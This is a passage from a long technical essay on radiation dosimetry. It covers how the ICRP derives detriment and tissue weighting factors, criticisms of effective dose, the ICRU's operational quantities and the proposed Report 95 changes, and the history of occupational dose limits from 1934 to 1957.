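The weights depend on what counts as harm. In 1977 the ICRP counted deaths from cancer and serious heritable disease in the first two generations of descendants. Since 1991 it has used a broader measure called detriment, which it defines as the total harm to health in an exposed group and its descendants. Detriment combines fatal cancers, non-fatal cancers, severe heritable effects and the years of life lost.

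For each type of cancer the calculation is

detriment = *R* × [*k* + *q* × (1 − *k*)] × *l*

*R* is the number of cases that a given dose causes, and *k* is the fraction that are fatal. A fatal case counts as 1 and a non-fatal case as *q*, which is between 0 and 1 and is larger for more lethal cancers because the ICRP assumes their survivors suffer more. *l* is the years of life lost to this cancer relative to the average for all cancers.

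The table gives the ICRP's 2007 figures for five organs. Cases and detriment are adjusted for low doses and given per 10,000 people who each receive 1 Gy of gamma rays to the whole body.

| Organ | Cases | Fraction fatal | Relative years of life lost | Detriment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 114 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 90.3 |
| Breast | 112 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 79.8 |
| Red bone marrow (leukaemia) | 42 | 0.67 | 1.63 | 61.5 |
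| Thyroid | 33 | 0.07 | 1.29 | 12.7 |
| Skin | 1,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 4.0 |

For the thyroid, *q* is about 0.25, so the bracket is 0.07 + 0.25 × 0.93, or about 0.30. Multiplying 33 by 0.30 and 1.29 gives 12.8, which differs slightly from the table because of rounding. Skin cancers make up more than half of the expected cancers in the ICRP's calculation but less than 1 per cent of the detriment, because almost nobody dies of them. Leukaemia's share of the detriment is larger than its share of the cases because it often kills people young.

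The total detriment from all organs and heritable effects is 574 per 10,000 people per gray, or 5.7 per cent per sievert. For people of working age it is 4.2 per cent. The ICRP rounds these figures to a fatal cancer risk of about 5 per cent per sievert.

Some of the numbers in this calculation don't depend on radiation. *Impact of updating the non-radiation parameters in the ICRP 103 detriment model* points out that better diagnosis and treatment can change the detriment even when radiation causes the same number of cancers. If doctors learned to cure most lung cancer, the lung's weighting factor would fall and those of other organs would rise.

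### The Life Span Study

Most of the cancer figures come from the Life Span Study, which has followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. American and Japanese researchers selected about 120,000 people, mostly using Japan's 1950 census. About 94,000 of them had been in one of the cities when it was bombed, and the rest had been away.

The researchers learn of deaths through Japan's national family registration system, which makes it hard to lose track of anyone who stays in the country. Since 1958 they have also learned of new cancers through tumour registries in the two cities. They estimated the dose to each survivor's organs from where the person had been, what was in the way and how the bomb's radiation travelled through the air. They have these estimates for about 87,000 people, about four-fifths of whom received less than 100 mGy.

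To estimate the risk per sievert from these records, analysts first compare cancer rates among people of the same sex, age and city who received different doses. Preston and colleagues (2007) analysed solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph systems) from 1958 to 1998. They estimated that a dose of 1 Gy at age 30 raised the rate of these cancers at age 70 by about 35 per cent in men and 58 per cent in women. If 1,000 unexposed women aged 70 would develop 10 such cancers in a year, 1,000 women who had received 1 Gy at 30 would develop about 16.

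Analysts then project this excess over a whole lifetime, because many survivors were still alive. For each future year, they multiply the excess cancer rate by the chance of living that long, and then add up the results.

They must also transfer the result from Japan to other countries, which is harder. Stomach cancer was much more common in post-war Japan than in the United States, and breast cancer was much rarer. If radiation multiplies the existing rate, 1 Gy causes more breast cancers in American women than in Japanese women. If it adds a fixed number of cases, 1 Gy causes the same number in both groups. The ICRP uses the additive model for the breast, the multiplicative model for the thyroid and skin, a mixture of 30 per cent multiplicative and 70 per cent additive for the lung, and an even mixture for most other organs. Martin (2020), in *Effective dose in medicine*, notes that committee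 members chose these proportions by expert opinion. The ICRP averages the results over four Asian, two European and one American population.

The last step is to apply the bomb survivors' cancer risk to the small doses that workers and patients receive. Among the survivors, solid cancers increase roughly in a straight line with dose, starting at about 50 to 100 mGy and continuing up to a few gray. Below that range, the ICRP assumes that the line continues to zero, but it halves the slope for solid cancers because small or slow doses usually do less damage per gray in laboratory experiments. This divisor of 2 is called the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor. The National Research Council's 2006 review used 1.5 instead, which raises the estimated risk at low doses by a third.

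No study can settle the question directly. Martin estimates that one would need tens of millions of people with known doses and as many unexposed people for comparison. Effective dose nevertheless depends on the straight line, because if the harm per millisievert varied with the dose a person had already received, doses from different years or to different organs could not simply be added.

The Life Span Study is much better evidence than anything else for setting organ weights, since it covers both sexes, all ages and nearly every organ over a wide range of doses. Its weaknesses are that the survivors received their dose in an instant, and that they may have been hardier than average, since everyone in the study had lived through the bombing and the five years after it. The number of radiation cancers is also small. Preston and colleagues attributed about 850 of some 17,400 solid cancers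 to radiation, and the estimate for each organ depends on its fraction of those 850. The ICRP partly accounts for this uncertainty by rounding the organs' shares into a few groups instead of giving each organ its own figure.

### What moved the weights

| Organ | Weight, 1977 | Weight, 1991 | Weight, 2007 | Calculated share of detriment, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.139 |
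| Gonads | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.061 |
| Red bone marrow | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.107 |
| Thyroid | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.022 |

The ICRP cut the breast's weight by two-thirds in 1991, although its estimate of the harm to the breast had risen. In 1977 the commission put that harm at 25 per 10,000 people per sievert out of a total of 165, a share of 0.15. In its 1990 recommendations, it raised the figure to about 36, but out of a total of 725, a share of 0.05. The total had more than quadrupled because the bomb doses had been revised, many more survivors had developed solid cancers as they grew old, and the commission had started to count non-fatal cancers. The 1990 recommendations also gave the stomach and colon their own weights.

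The breast's share of the weighting rose again in 2007. The commission now relied mainly on new cases of cancer instead of deaths, which had understated the harm from a disease that most patients survive. Longer follow-up had also revealed more breast cancer among women exposed as girls.

The weight for the gonads fell because the estimated risk of heritable disease fell, from 1.3 per cent per sievert in 1990 to 0.2 in 2007. The earlier estimate covered all future generations, while the later one covers two. Geneticists had also concluded that many mutations that radiation causes in eggs and sperm never appear in a child, because the embryo does not survive. The remaining weight of 0.08 includes the risk of ovarian cancer.

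The marrow's weight stayed at 0.12 while its calculated share of the detriment varied between about 0.11 and 0.14. *Note on dose conversion for radon exposure* explains that the ICRP allows only four different weights, so an organ's weight can differ noticeably from its share. The lung, for example, has a share of 0.157 but a weight of 0.12. The ICRP deliberately gave the thyroid a weight nearly twice its share because thyroid cancer after irradiation mostly affects people exposed as children. It gave the brain and the salivary glands a weight of 0.01 each, although it had no separate risk estimate for either.

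Otto (2025), in *Sensitivity of effective dose to changes in tissue weighting factors*, tested how much the choice of weights affects effective dose, using calculated organ doses for people standing in broad beams of photons or neutrons. He set each of the 15 weights in turn to zero and then to twice its value, adjusting the others so that the total stayed at 1. Doubling the gonads' weight to 0.16, for example, means reducing each of the others by about 9 per cent.

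For photons above 50 keV, the effective dose mostly changed by less than 5 per cent, with larger changes only for the breast and the red marrow. For neutrons, it mostly changed by less than 4 per cent, but changing the breast's weight shifted it by up to 15 per cent at about 1 MeV when the beam came from the front. Penetrating radiation gives most organs similar doses, so their weighted average barely depends on the weights.

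Low-energy photons are different because they stop near the surface of the body. When they came from the front, changing the breast's weight moved the effective dose by up to 60 per cent, and changing the skin's weight by up to 30 per cent. Otto considers this less serious than it looks, because photons of such low energy contribute very little effective dose. He also expects real revisions to the weights to be much smaller than the changes he tested.

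His result is reassuring for most workers exposed to radiation from outside the body. It does not apply when the radiation reaches only one organ, because the effective dose then changes in proportion to that organ's weight. An equivalent dose of 10 mSv to the breast alone gave an effective dose of 1.5 mSv under the 1977 weights, 0.5 mSv under the 1991 weights, and 1.2 mSv under the 2007 weights.

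### 100 millisieverts to the thyroid

Suppose someone swallows iodine-131 and the thyroid receives an equivalent dose of 100 mSv, while the other organs receive so little that it can be ignored. The effective dose is

0.04 × 100 mSv = 4 mSv

Both figures are correct and have the same unit. Ferrari, Manenti and Malizia (2023), in *Sievert or Gray*, name this shared unit as a source of confusion.

When only the thyroid is irradiated, an equivalent dose of 100 mSv to it gives an effective dose of 4 mSv. If a newspaper reports this as "a dose of 100 millisieverts", most readers will think the whole body received 100 mSv, which would carry 25 times the detriment. If a company reports "a dose of 4 millisieverts", they will think of a dose spread over the whole body, like a year or two of natural background radiation, although the thyroid received all of it. The newspaper should write "an equivalent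 dose to the thyroid of 100 mSv", and the company "an effective dose of 4 mSv".

The difference is more serious at high doses. The emergency guidance that Ferrari and colleagues summarise calls for an immediate medical examination when the thyroid has absorbed 2 Gy from radioactive material in the body. For iodine-131, 2 Gy to the thyroid is an effective dose of only 80 mSv, which would not by itself suggest injury to any organ. Ferrari and colleagues, like Pradhan, therefore recommend using grays when doses are high.

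Even a correctly labelled effective dose of 4 mSv says little about the risk to a particular person. Harrison and colleagues give lifetime risks of thyroid cancer by age and sex for a mixed European and American population. For a thyroid dose of 100 mGy they come to the following:

| Person exposed | Expected thyroid cancers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Girl under 10 | 19 |
| Boy under 10 | 4 |
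| Woman aged 30 to 39 | 1 |
| Man aged 30 to 39 | 0.3 |

The girl's risk is about 60 times the man's for the same thyroid dose, but the thyroid's weight is 0.04 for both. Martin advises doctors to report the organ dose instead of the effective dose when a procedure irradiates essentially one organ, as with radioiodine in the thyroid, mammography and CT scans of the head.

### Brenner's case for replacing it

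David Brenner, a radiation physicist at Columbia University, argued in *Effective dose* (2008) that the quantity was a flawed concept and that radiologists should replace it. His main objection was that its weights were a committee's subjective mixture of cancer, shortened life and heritable disease. He also objected that the weights ignore age and sex, although each type of harm depends on these in its own way.

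He proposed a quantity called effective risk, the sum of the organ doses, each multiplied by the lifetime risk of cancer per unit dose in that organ. In the derivation above, this is Σ *r*_T × H_T, with cancer as the only harm and without the final division that turns the sum back into sieverts. The result is a probability, which a doctor can explain to a patient, and it can be calculated separately by age and sex. For the girl under 10 in the table it would be 0.19 per cent, and for the man in his thirties 0.003 per cent.

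Brenner was right about age and sex, and the ICRP's own figures support him. For uniform exposure to gamma rays, Harrison and colleagues estimated a lifetime cancer risk of 18.5 per cent per gray for a girl under 10, compared with 5.0 per cent for a man in his thirties and 1.9 per cent for a man in his sixties.

His objection to committee judgement is less convincing, because effective risk would depend on many of the same judgements. Somebody would still have to choose between the additive and multiplicative models and decide how far to reduce the risk at low doses. If effective risk counted cases of cancer, somebody would also have to decide how to count skin cancers, which number 1,000 per 10,000 people and are mostly curable.

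Counting only deaths avoids that problem. *Do we really need the "detriment" for radiation protection?* proposes replacing detriment with the risk of dying. Most organs' shares of the total would change by a few tens of per cent. The lung's would rise by 56 per cent and the thyroid's would fall by 74 per cent. The paper treats these changes as tolerable because the risks are so uncertain. The risk of dying would be much easier to explain than detriment, but thyroid cancer in children, which is seldom fatal, would count for almost nothing.

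A probability may also look more precise than it is. Martin puts the uncertainty of effective dose at about 40 per cent for medical imaging, even when it is used only to compare procedures for a standard person. The cancer risk to that person could be three times higher or lower than the estimate, and the uncertainty could be greater still if the straight-line relation between dose and risk fails at low doses. He therefore recommends giving doses below 1 mSv to one significant figure and describing the risk in words, such as "very low" for 1 to 10 mSv.

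The ICRP answered in Publication 147, where Harrison and colleagues describe effective dose as a quantity for managing protection against cancer and heritable effects. A manager can use it to compare two ways of doing a job, or to check a worker's total dose against a limit. For these purposes the commission prefers one set of weights for everyone, which it considers fair and workable. Effective dose is only an "approximate indicator of possible risk". To estimate an individual's risk, Harrison and colleagues would combine the absorbed organ doses with risk figures for that person's age, sex and population, which is close to what Brenner wanted.

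The 2007 recommendations had already ruled out some uses of effective dose, including studies of disease in populations and detailed investigations of one person's past exposure. The commission also warned against predicting deaths by multiplying tiny doses by large populations. If 10 million people each received 0.01 mSv, the doses would total 100 sieverts, and at 5 per cent per sievert the calculation would predict five cancer deaths. About two million of those people would die of cancer anyway, and nobody knows whether the risk per sievert at such a low dose is close to 5 per cent.

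People do use effective dose in these ways, however, and defining it as a unit of harm more or less encourages this. In *How effective is effective dose as a predictor of radiation risk?*, McCollough, Christner and Kofler told radiologists that effective dose "is not the risk for any one individual". The ICRP's defence is sound for a manager planning work but weaker for a doctor advising a patient, because the patient wants to know their own risk, which effective dose cannot give.

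Harrison and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that the commission could calculate a separate effective dose for each sex and age group, using weights specific to that group. This is possible because the computer models now cover both sexes at several ages. It would answer the criticism that the present system does not protect women and children adequately. A reference level of 5 mSv would then explicitly correspond to a different risk for a child than for an adult.

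### What the next weights may count

The ICRP has been reviewing how it calculates detriment since 2016, when it set up a task group to document the method. According to *History of radiation detriment and its calculation methodology*, the calculation is complex and depends on information from many sources and on judgement. The commission's recalculation of detriment for the whole population mostly agreed with its 2007 results. ICRP (2022) saw no need to change the weights for the time being, but said a future revision might affect them.

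Germany's environment ministry and its Federal Office for Radiation Protection held a workshop in Munich in November 2024 to prepare proposals for the next recommendations. *Fit for purpose* (Birschwilks, Azimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports broad agreement that detriment needs considerable revision. The participants wanted to add diseases of the heart and blood vessels to it and drop heritable disease.

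The ICRP leaves circulatory disease out of detriment because it treats the disease as a tissue reaction with a threshold of about 0.5 Gy. Birschwilks and colleagues cite newer studies of bomb survivors and workers, and a large combined analysis from 2023, in which the risk rises with dose over a wide range and may also rise below that threshold. The effect of doses under 100 mGy is still unclear. Birschwilks and colleagues want the ICRP to develop methods for including circulatory disease as rigorously as cancer.

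Giving circulatory disease a weight would be difficult, because weights belong to organs and nobody has established which tissue's dose matters for a stroke or a heart attack. It could be the heart, the arteries, the kidneys, the brain or some combination. Circulatory disease is also so common that even a small proportional increase means many cases, so a substantial weight for it could force the commission to change the dose limits. Birschwilks and colleagues mention replacing detriment with disability-adjusted life years, which add the years lost to early death to the years lived with illness.

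The case against counting heritable disease is stronger. Since studies of the children of irradiated people have not detected any caused by radiation, the ICRP's estimate combines the mutation rate in irradiated mice with figures for how common inherited diseases are in people, mostly from studies done in the 1970s and 1980s in places such as Hungary and British Columbia. Birschwilks and colleagues consider this inconsistent with the commission's cancer risk estimates, which use data on people.

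Removing heritable effects would cut only 25 of the 574 units of detriment, so most weights would hardly change. But the gonads' share would fall from 0.061 to about 0.02, because only ovarian cancer would still count toward it, and the effective dose from a pelvic X-ray would be lower. Many people still fear harm to future children, and the workshop proposed addressing that fear separately, possibly with a tighter restriction on doses during the years when people have children.

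The participants also wanted the calculation to be simpler and easier to follow. Dropping heritable effects would simplify it, but adding circulatory disease, separate risk models for each cancer and a full account of the uncertainties would complicate it. Otto expects the next general recommendations in the early 2030s.

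## What a dosimeter reads in place of effective dose

Many countries require employers to determine and limit their workers' effective dose, but no instrument can measure it because nobody can put detectors throughout a worker's organs. Physicists instead calculate it with the ICRP's computer models of the body. The ICRP has published the results for broad beams of a single energy that strike the body from the front, the back or either side, and for radiation that arrives from all around.

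These results are useful only to someone who knows the energy and direction of the radiation. A nurse beside an X-ray table does not know either for the photons scattering off the patient, and both change as she moves. She wears a dosimeter, usually a small badge on the chest, and its reading has to be used in place of her effective dose.

### The operational quantities of 1985

The ICRP's 1977 recommendations set limits in quantities that nobody could measure. Pradhan explains that measuring them would have required the absorbed dose and the quality factor at every point of every relevant organ. In 1985 the ICRU responded with operational quantities in its Report 39, which give the dose equivalent at a single point in a simple object. It developed them further in reports of 1988 and 1992. The operational quantities apply only to radiation from outside the body, so a badge cannot register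 plutonium that its wearer has inhaled.

The quantity for surveying a room is the ambient dose equivalent, H\*(10). *Radiation protection at CERN* (2013), a text from the European particle physics laboratory, defines it using an imaginary sphere of tissue-like material, 30 centimetres across and centred on the instrument's position. The definition assumes that the radiation is as strong throughout the sphere as it is at that position, and that it all comes from one direction. The ambient dose equivalent is the dose equivalent 10 millimetres below the surface on the side facing the radiation. Because the definition treats all the radiation as coming from one direction, the result doesn't depend on the real radiation's direction, and a surveyor can point the instrument any way round.

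A badge measures the personal dose equivalent, Hp(10), which is the dose equivalent in tissue 10 millimetres below the place where the worker wears it. The same quantity at 0.07 millimetres estimates the dose to the skin, and at 3 millimetres the dose to the lens of the eye. The ICRU first defined separate badge quantities for penetrating and superficial radiation, and merged them in 1993.

Both quantities use the older quality factor, because the ICRU defined them before the ICRP adopted radiation weighting factors. For photons this makes no difference, since both factors are 1.

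### From the national standard to the badge

A badge reading in millisieverts depends on a chain of comparisons. A national standards laboratory first measures the air kerma in a beam with a free-air chamber or, for gamma rays, a cavity chamber. It then calibrates a portable ionization chamber, which transfers the value to other laboratories.

A calibration laboratory sets up a beam described in the international standard ISO 4037 and measures the air kerma with the portable chamber. It multiplies the result by a conversion coefficient, calculated for a block of simulated tissue, to get the personal dose equivalent. For caesium-137 gamma rays the coefficient is about 1.21 sieverts per gray, so an air kerma of 1 mGy corresponds to 1.21 mSv. Physicists call the resulting dose equivalent the conventional true value, *C*. According to BIPM, the international bureau that coordinates measurement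 standards, few physical standards for dose equivalent exist, and laboratories normally calculate it.

A technician now fixes the badge to a block that scatters radiation much as a human trunk would, and exposes it to the same beam. If the badge indicates a value *M*, its response is

*R* = *M* / *C*

If a badge shows 1.10 mSv in the caesium beam, where the reference value is 1.21 mSv, its response is 1.10 / 1.21, or 0.91, so the monitoring service multiplies its later readings by 1.1. The technician repeats the test with X-ray beams of different energies, because most detectors respond more strongly to some energies than to others. Designers even out the response by covering the detector with layers of plastic and metal.

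Many badges contain crystals that store some of the energy they absorb and release it as light when the monitoring service heats or illuminates them. The service calculates a personal dose equivalent from the light. If the result is well below the dose limit, safety officers customarily treat it as the effective dose (Otto, 2025, *The New Operational Quantity Ambient Dose in Environmental Radiation Monitoring*).

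The operational quantities stand in for effective dose. Instruments can measure them, and each reading can be traced to a national standard. The ICRU also intended them to come out slightly higher than effective dose, so that a worker whose badge shows less than the limit should have received less than the limit.

### Where the reading and the effective dose part

For low-energy photons, the dosimeter reading is considerably higher than the effective dose. About 40 per cent of the photons in a 25 keV beam interact within the first 10 millimetres of tissue, and more than 99 per cent within the first 10 centimetres. The dose at a depth of 10 millimetres, which the dosimeter estimates, is therefore much higher than the dose to organs deep in the trunk, which account for much of the weighting in effective dose.

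The table compares personal dose equivalent with effective dose for beams that strike a person from the front with an air kerma of 1 mGy. The personal dose equivalents use the coefficients in ISO 4037, and the effective doses are derived from calculations in *Response of Photon Dosimeters and Survey Instruments to New Operational Quantities* (Otto, 2018).

| Beam | Mean photon energy | Personal dose equivalent | Effective dose | Ratio |
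|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 25 keV | 0.79 mSv | 0.24 mSv | 3.4 |
| X-rays | 33 keV | 1.17 mSv | 0.53 mSv | 2.2 |
| X-rays | 48 keV | 1.65 mSv | 1.03 mSv | 1.6 |
| X-rays | 83 keV | 1.88 mSv | 1.42 mSv | 1.3 |
| Caesium-137 gamma rays | 662 keV | 1.21 mSv | 1.02 mSv | 1.2 |

For photons of a single energy, the ratio of the dosimeter reading to effective dose can reach five. Genetay, Otto and colleagues (2026), in *A dosimetry innovation using hybrid pixel detectors in interventional theatres*, put the overestimate at about a factor of two for energies below 100 keV, the range of medical X-rays. That is a reasonable approximation for hospital work, although the ratio depends on the beam.

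An overestimate does not endanger anyone whose dose is compared with a limit, but overestimates that differ between workers can mislead someone comparing them. Suppose a nurse's badge shows 5.5 mSv from X-rays averaging 33 keV, and a technician's badge shows 3 mSv from a caesium source. If neither wore a lead apron and all the radiation came from the front, both received an effective dose of about 2.5 mSv. Going by the badges, a manager with money to shield only one of them would choose the nurse, although their estimated risk is the same.

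The quantities also estimate effective dose poorly at high energies, and whether they are too high or too low depends on how physicists calculate the coefficients. A photon of 10 MeV sets electrons moving that travel several centimetres through tissue, so the dose is still building up at a depth of 10 millimetres. A calculation that follows these electrons gives a dose equivalent at that depth below the effective dose. The published coefficients use the kerma approximation, which assumes that electrons deposit their energy where the photons release them. According to Otto, the published coefficients therefore overestimate effective dose above about 3 MeV, where a full calculation would underestimate it.

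The ICRU considers the 1985 quantities acceptable for photons between 70 keV and 3 MeV. That range covers most of the radiation around a nuclear reactor but excludes much of the scattered radiation in a hospital and some of the radiation around particle accelerators. The ICRU's published coefficients also covered only photons, electrons and neutrons.

### Report 95

In 2020 the ICRU, jointly with the ICRP, published Report 95, which replaces the sphere and the fixed depth. The new quantities are the effective dose itself, calculated in the ICRP's models of the body for a given radiation and direction. For photons, the ambient dose is

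H\* = *h*\* × *K*ₐ

where *K*ₐ is the air kerma at the place of measurement and *h*\* is the largest effective dose per unit of air kerma that radiation of that energy can cause from any of the standard directions. At low energies the largest value comes from the front. From about 7 MeV it comes from the back, and at still higher energies from radiation arriving on all sides. Taking the largest value keeps the result on the safe side when nobody knows which way a person will face.

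The personal dose, Hp, uses the effective dose for the angle at which the radiation arrives. For a beam from the front it equals the effective dose in the table above, so an air kerma of 1 mGy at 33 keV gives 0.53 mSv instead of 1.17. For the skin and the lens of the eye, the report uses absorbed dose in grays, in line with the ICRP's plan to stop using equivalent dose for limits meant to prevent tissue reactions. It also gives coefficients for protons, muons, pions and helium ions, which matter around accelerators.

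The old quantities described the dose at a point in tissue, which a physicist could in principle measure by putting a tiny chamber inside a tissue-equivalent sphere. The new ones are a measurement of the radiation field multiplied by a number from a computer model. In practice this changes little, because calibration laboratories already worked that way. The advantage is that the badge reading and the dose limit are now based on the same model of the body.

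The strongest reason to adopt the report is the overestimate in hospitals. Staff who carry out X-ray-guided operations are among the most exposed workers in the world, according to Genetay and colleagues. To study these workers' illnesses, researchers have to convert badge readings into organ doses, which requires guessing the photon energies.

### What a change would cost

The effect of the ICRU's proposal varies widely by dosimeter. Otto, a CERN physicist, has estimated how existing dosimeters would respond by applying the new coefficients to published test results. He also helped to present the proposal, but his method is simple division and the manufacturers' own data support it.

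Geiger counters and steel-walled ionization chambers are easy to adapt to the new quantities because their casings stop most photons below 50 to 80 keV, the range where the old and new quantities differ most. Above about 100 keV the two are nearly proportional, so adjusting the calibration by about 15 per cent is enough.

Badges and small environmental dosimeters are harder, because their designers made them sensitive to low energies to match the old quantity. One Austrian environmental dosimeter would overestimate the new ambient dose more than fivefold at 15 keV. Metal filters would reduce the error, but Otto warns that they would also make the dosimeter less sensitive, and these devices often have to measure only a few millisieverts a year. For badges with several detectors behind different filters, a new formula for combining the readings may be enough.

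A detector that measures the energy of each photon avoids the problem, since software can apply either set of coefficients to the same data. Genetay and colleagues tested one such detector, the Timepix4, whose development CERN hosts. It is a silicon chip with about 230,000 pixels. It was accurate to within 5 per cent for both the old and new ambient quantities in X-ray beams of up to 70 kilovolts, but its error grew to about 20 per cent at 120 kilovolts. It does not work well above 150 keV, and the team tested it only in laboratory beams, so it cannot yet replace ordinary badges.

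Lower readings would also cause problems. Lips, Anderson and colleagues, in *Reflection on the Proposed Changes to Dose Quantities*, estimate that the recorded dose for the same maintenance job at a nuclear power plant would fall by about 20 per cent. The paper gives the view of a working group of the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international body. Birschwilks and colleagues expect hospital readings for low-energy photons to halve. Both sets of authors warn that workers might mistake the drop for a real improvement and become careless, for example by using less shielding, though neither has evidence that this would happen. Anyone comparing a worker's doses before and after the change would also need to know which quantity each figure used, because both would be in millisieverts.

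Large organisations could not replace all their instruments at once, so they would have to use old and new ones side by side. Four of the six quantities would also change from sieverts to grays. Lips and colleagues compare this with the move from rem to sieverts. In 2011, Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, estimated that the move to sieverts would cost it more than 2 million US dollars.

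Another objection is that the new quantities contain the tissue weighting factors, so revising those weights would change what every badge is supposed to measure. Birschwilks and colleagues fear that dosimeters designed for Report 95 might then no longer estimate effective dose properly. Otto's test of the weights suggests that this risk is small except for low-energy photons from the front, but these are the photons for which the new quantities should bring the largest improvement. The ICRP could avoid the problem by fixing the coefficients for a long period even if the weights changed, although the measured quantities would then diverge from effective dose again.

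### Who supports it

Support for adopting the new quantities depends on the energies each group works with. Researchers at accelerators and in hospital physics would gain accuracy where the old quantities are worst. Lips and colleagues accept that benefit, but argue that the nuclear industry already works within the range where the old quantities perform well and tolerates errors of 10 to 20 per cent in field measurements. For a power plant, the new quantities would correct an error of about that size, always lowering the recorded dose. The objection is reasonable for the industry's own workers but has little bearing on nurses and surgeons.

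The German workshop of 2024 also raised doubts. Birschwilks and colleagues question whether the gain in protection justifies the effort, and worry that poorer countries would keep the old system, making it harder to compare the doses of workers who cross borders. HERCA, the association of European radiation protection authorities, wants the ICRP to assess how any change would affect national regulations before recommending it, and to show a clear benefit that outweighs the drawbacks. In October 2025 the head of a German monitoring service gave a talk on the controversies over Report 95 at the ICRP's symposium, according to Mirion's own company notice, *ICRP 2025 in Abu Dhabi* (2025).

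Even supporters expect a slow transition. The ICRU recommended a "gradual and prudent period of adoption", and estimates range from 10 to 20 years. EURADOS, a European network of dosimetry laboratories, agrees that the period should be long. It expects most users to choose a second set of photon coefficients, which still uses the kerma approximation. These coefficients would make it easier to redesign instruments for the energies that the existing quantities cover.

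No international decision had followed by the middle of 2026. In *Advancing Radiation Protection*, a talk given in Prague that June, Hajek, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) called adoption an "upcoming decision". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where Hajek works, had prepared a technical document on the consequences for monitoring services, manufacturers and regulators, and was planning workshops in Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region.

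## How dose limits and laws changed units

The ICRU defines quantities and the ICRP recommends limits, but these bind employers only once national governments adopt them into law, and some governments have taken more than a decade to adopt a new quantity. Since 1934, limits on workers' doses have been set in roentgens, rems and sieverts. The limits have fallen over that time, but because the quantity also changed, the size of the reduction cannot be worked out from the numbers alone.

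### The tolerance dose of 1934

In 1934 the committee that later became the ICRP set the first international limit for workers, a "tolerance dose" of 0.2 r a day or 1 r a week. Hamada and Fujimichi explain that the name was based on the assumption that radiation did no harm below a threshold, and that the limit relied largely on the dose that reddens skin. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller had proposed that X-ray workers should receive no more than a hundredth of that dose in a month. If 600 r reddens the skin, that is 6 r a month, or 0.2 r a day.

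The 1934 committee did not say where to measure the dose. A meter on a person's skin reads higher than one in empty air at the same place, because the body scatters some of the X-rays back. In an example from the National Committee on Radiation Protection, a treatment that delivers 200 r in air delivers between 220 and 300 r at the patient's skin. British physicists, following their practice in X-ray treatment, took the limit to mean the dose on the skin. Americans took it to mean the dose in air, although no American document stated this until the 1946 safety code for industrial X-rays.

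Most American specialists thought 0.2 r a day in air was too high, and from 1936 to 1948 the accepted figure in the United States was 0.1 r. This was nominally half the British limit, but the weekly doses to the skin were closer. Over a working week of five and a half days, 0.1 r a day comes to 0.55 r in air. If scattering adds 10 to 50 per cent, the skin receives 0.6 to 0.8 r a week, compared with 1 r in Britain.

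The American committee later called the difference "quite small and indeed irrelevant". That is fair for the X-ray machines most hospitals used, where scattering was strong, but for a beam that scattered little, the American limit for workers was still about 40 per cent lower than the British one.

### A weekly limit inside the body

In June 1948 Gioacchino Failla's subcommittee cut the American limit roughly in half, to 0.3 r a week. It also moved the place of measurement from the air to the blood-forming organs, which it assumed were 5 centimetres deep on average. With ordinary X-rays, scattering makes the dose at that depth slightly larger than the dose in air, so under the old limit these organs could receive more than 0.55 r a week.

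The subcommittee set separate limits of 0.6 r a week for the skin and 1.5 r for the hands and feet, and allowed people over 45 twice the weekly dose of younger adults. It specified the skin dose at a depth of 0.07 millimetres, where the dividing cells lie, and its report later put the lens of the eye at 3 millimetres. Badges today estimate the dose at the same two depths.

The committee gave several reasons for lowering the limit of 0.1 r a day, although nobody had direct evidence that it had harmed anyone. Large experiments on mice and rats suggested that the margin of safety was smaller than people had thought. Leukaemia was more common among radiologists than among other doctors, although the cases were too few for firm conclusions. New high-energy machines delivered more of their dose to internal organs. As radiation work spread, more of the population could pass on damaged genes.

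The committee also replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "permissible dose". Experiments had found no threshold for mutations, so strictly speaking no dose was harmless to future generations. The committee defined a permissible dose as one not expected to cause appreciable injury during a person's lifetime. The definition allowed for some risk, provided that an average person would readily accept it.

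The ICRP adopted the main points in 1950. The American committee did not publish its full report until September 1954, several years after people had begun using the limits.

### The two rules of 1954

After the ICRU introduced the rad in 1953, the American committee moved its limit from roentgens to rems without changing the number. By its own figures, 1 r of ordinary X-rays gives soft tissue a dose of 0.93 rad, so the old limit of 0.3 r a week was about 0.28 rem. The committee considered the difference insignificant for protection.

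Rule I in the 1954 report covers any type or mixture of ionizing radiation. It allows adults under 45 a weekly dose of 300 millirem in the blood-forming organs, the gonads and the lenses of the eyes, and 600 millirem in the skin. To apply it, an employer needed to know the absorbed dose inside the worker's body and the RBE of the radiation. The committee admitted that very few such measurements existed.

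Rule II covered people exposed only to X-rays or gamma rays below 3 MeV, as most workers were. It allowed 300 milliroentgens a week, measured in air at the most heavily irradiated place where the person worked. The committee accepted roentgens in air as a substitute for rems in the body because hospitals and factories already measured that way. The only other condition was that the gonads receive no more than 300 millirad.

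The two rules did not give exactly the same protection. Suppose a technician faces a beam of ordinary X-rays, a meter at that spot records 300 milliroentgens in a week, and the body scatters back another 50 per cent. The table treats a milliroentgen as a millirem, as the committee did.

| Part of the body | Weekly dose | Limit under Rule I | Result under Rule I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 450 millirem | 600 millirem | Within the limit |
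| Lens of the eye | 450 millirem | 300 millirem | Half as much again as the limit |
| Blood-forming organs | 300 millirem or slightly more | 300 millirem | At or slightly over the limit |

The same technician complies with Rule II. The committee knew about this discrepancy and defended it. Long experience with radiologists had not shown X-rays to be especially dangerous to the lens, and the strict limit for the eye was mainly a precaution against neutrons. A person who moves around also receives X-rays from several directions, so the doses inside the body are lower than the reading in air.

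The committee excluded photons above 3 MeV because the roentgen did not indicate the dose in tissue at those energies. It gave the example of X-rays from a 70-million-volt machine, where a skin dose of 100 r might leave only 10 rad in the skin, while bone marrow could absorb considerably more rads than one would expect from the number of roentgens.

In January 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated civilian nuclear work, issued radiation protection standards that defined the rad and the rem and set limits in rems. But the standards also wrote a shortcut into law by letting employers treat a measurement in air as the dose for X-rays and gamma rays up to 3 MeV.

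### Why the law wanted the word "dose"

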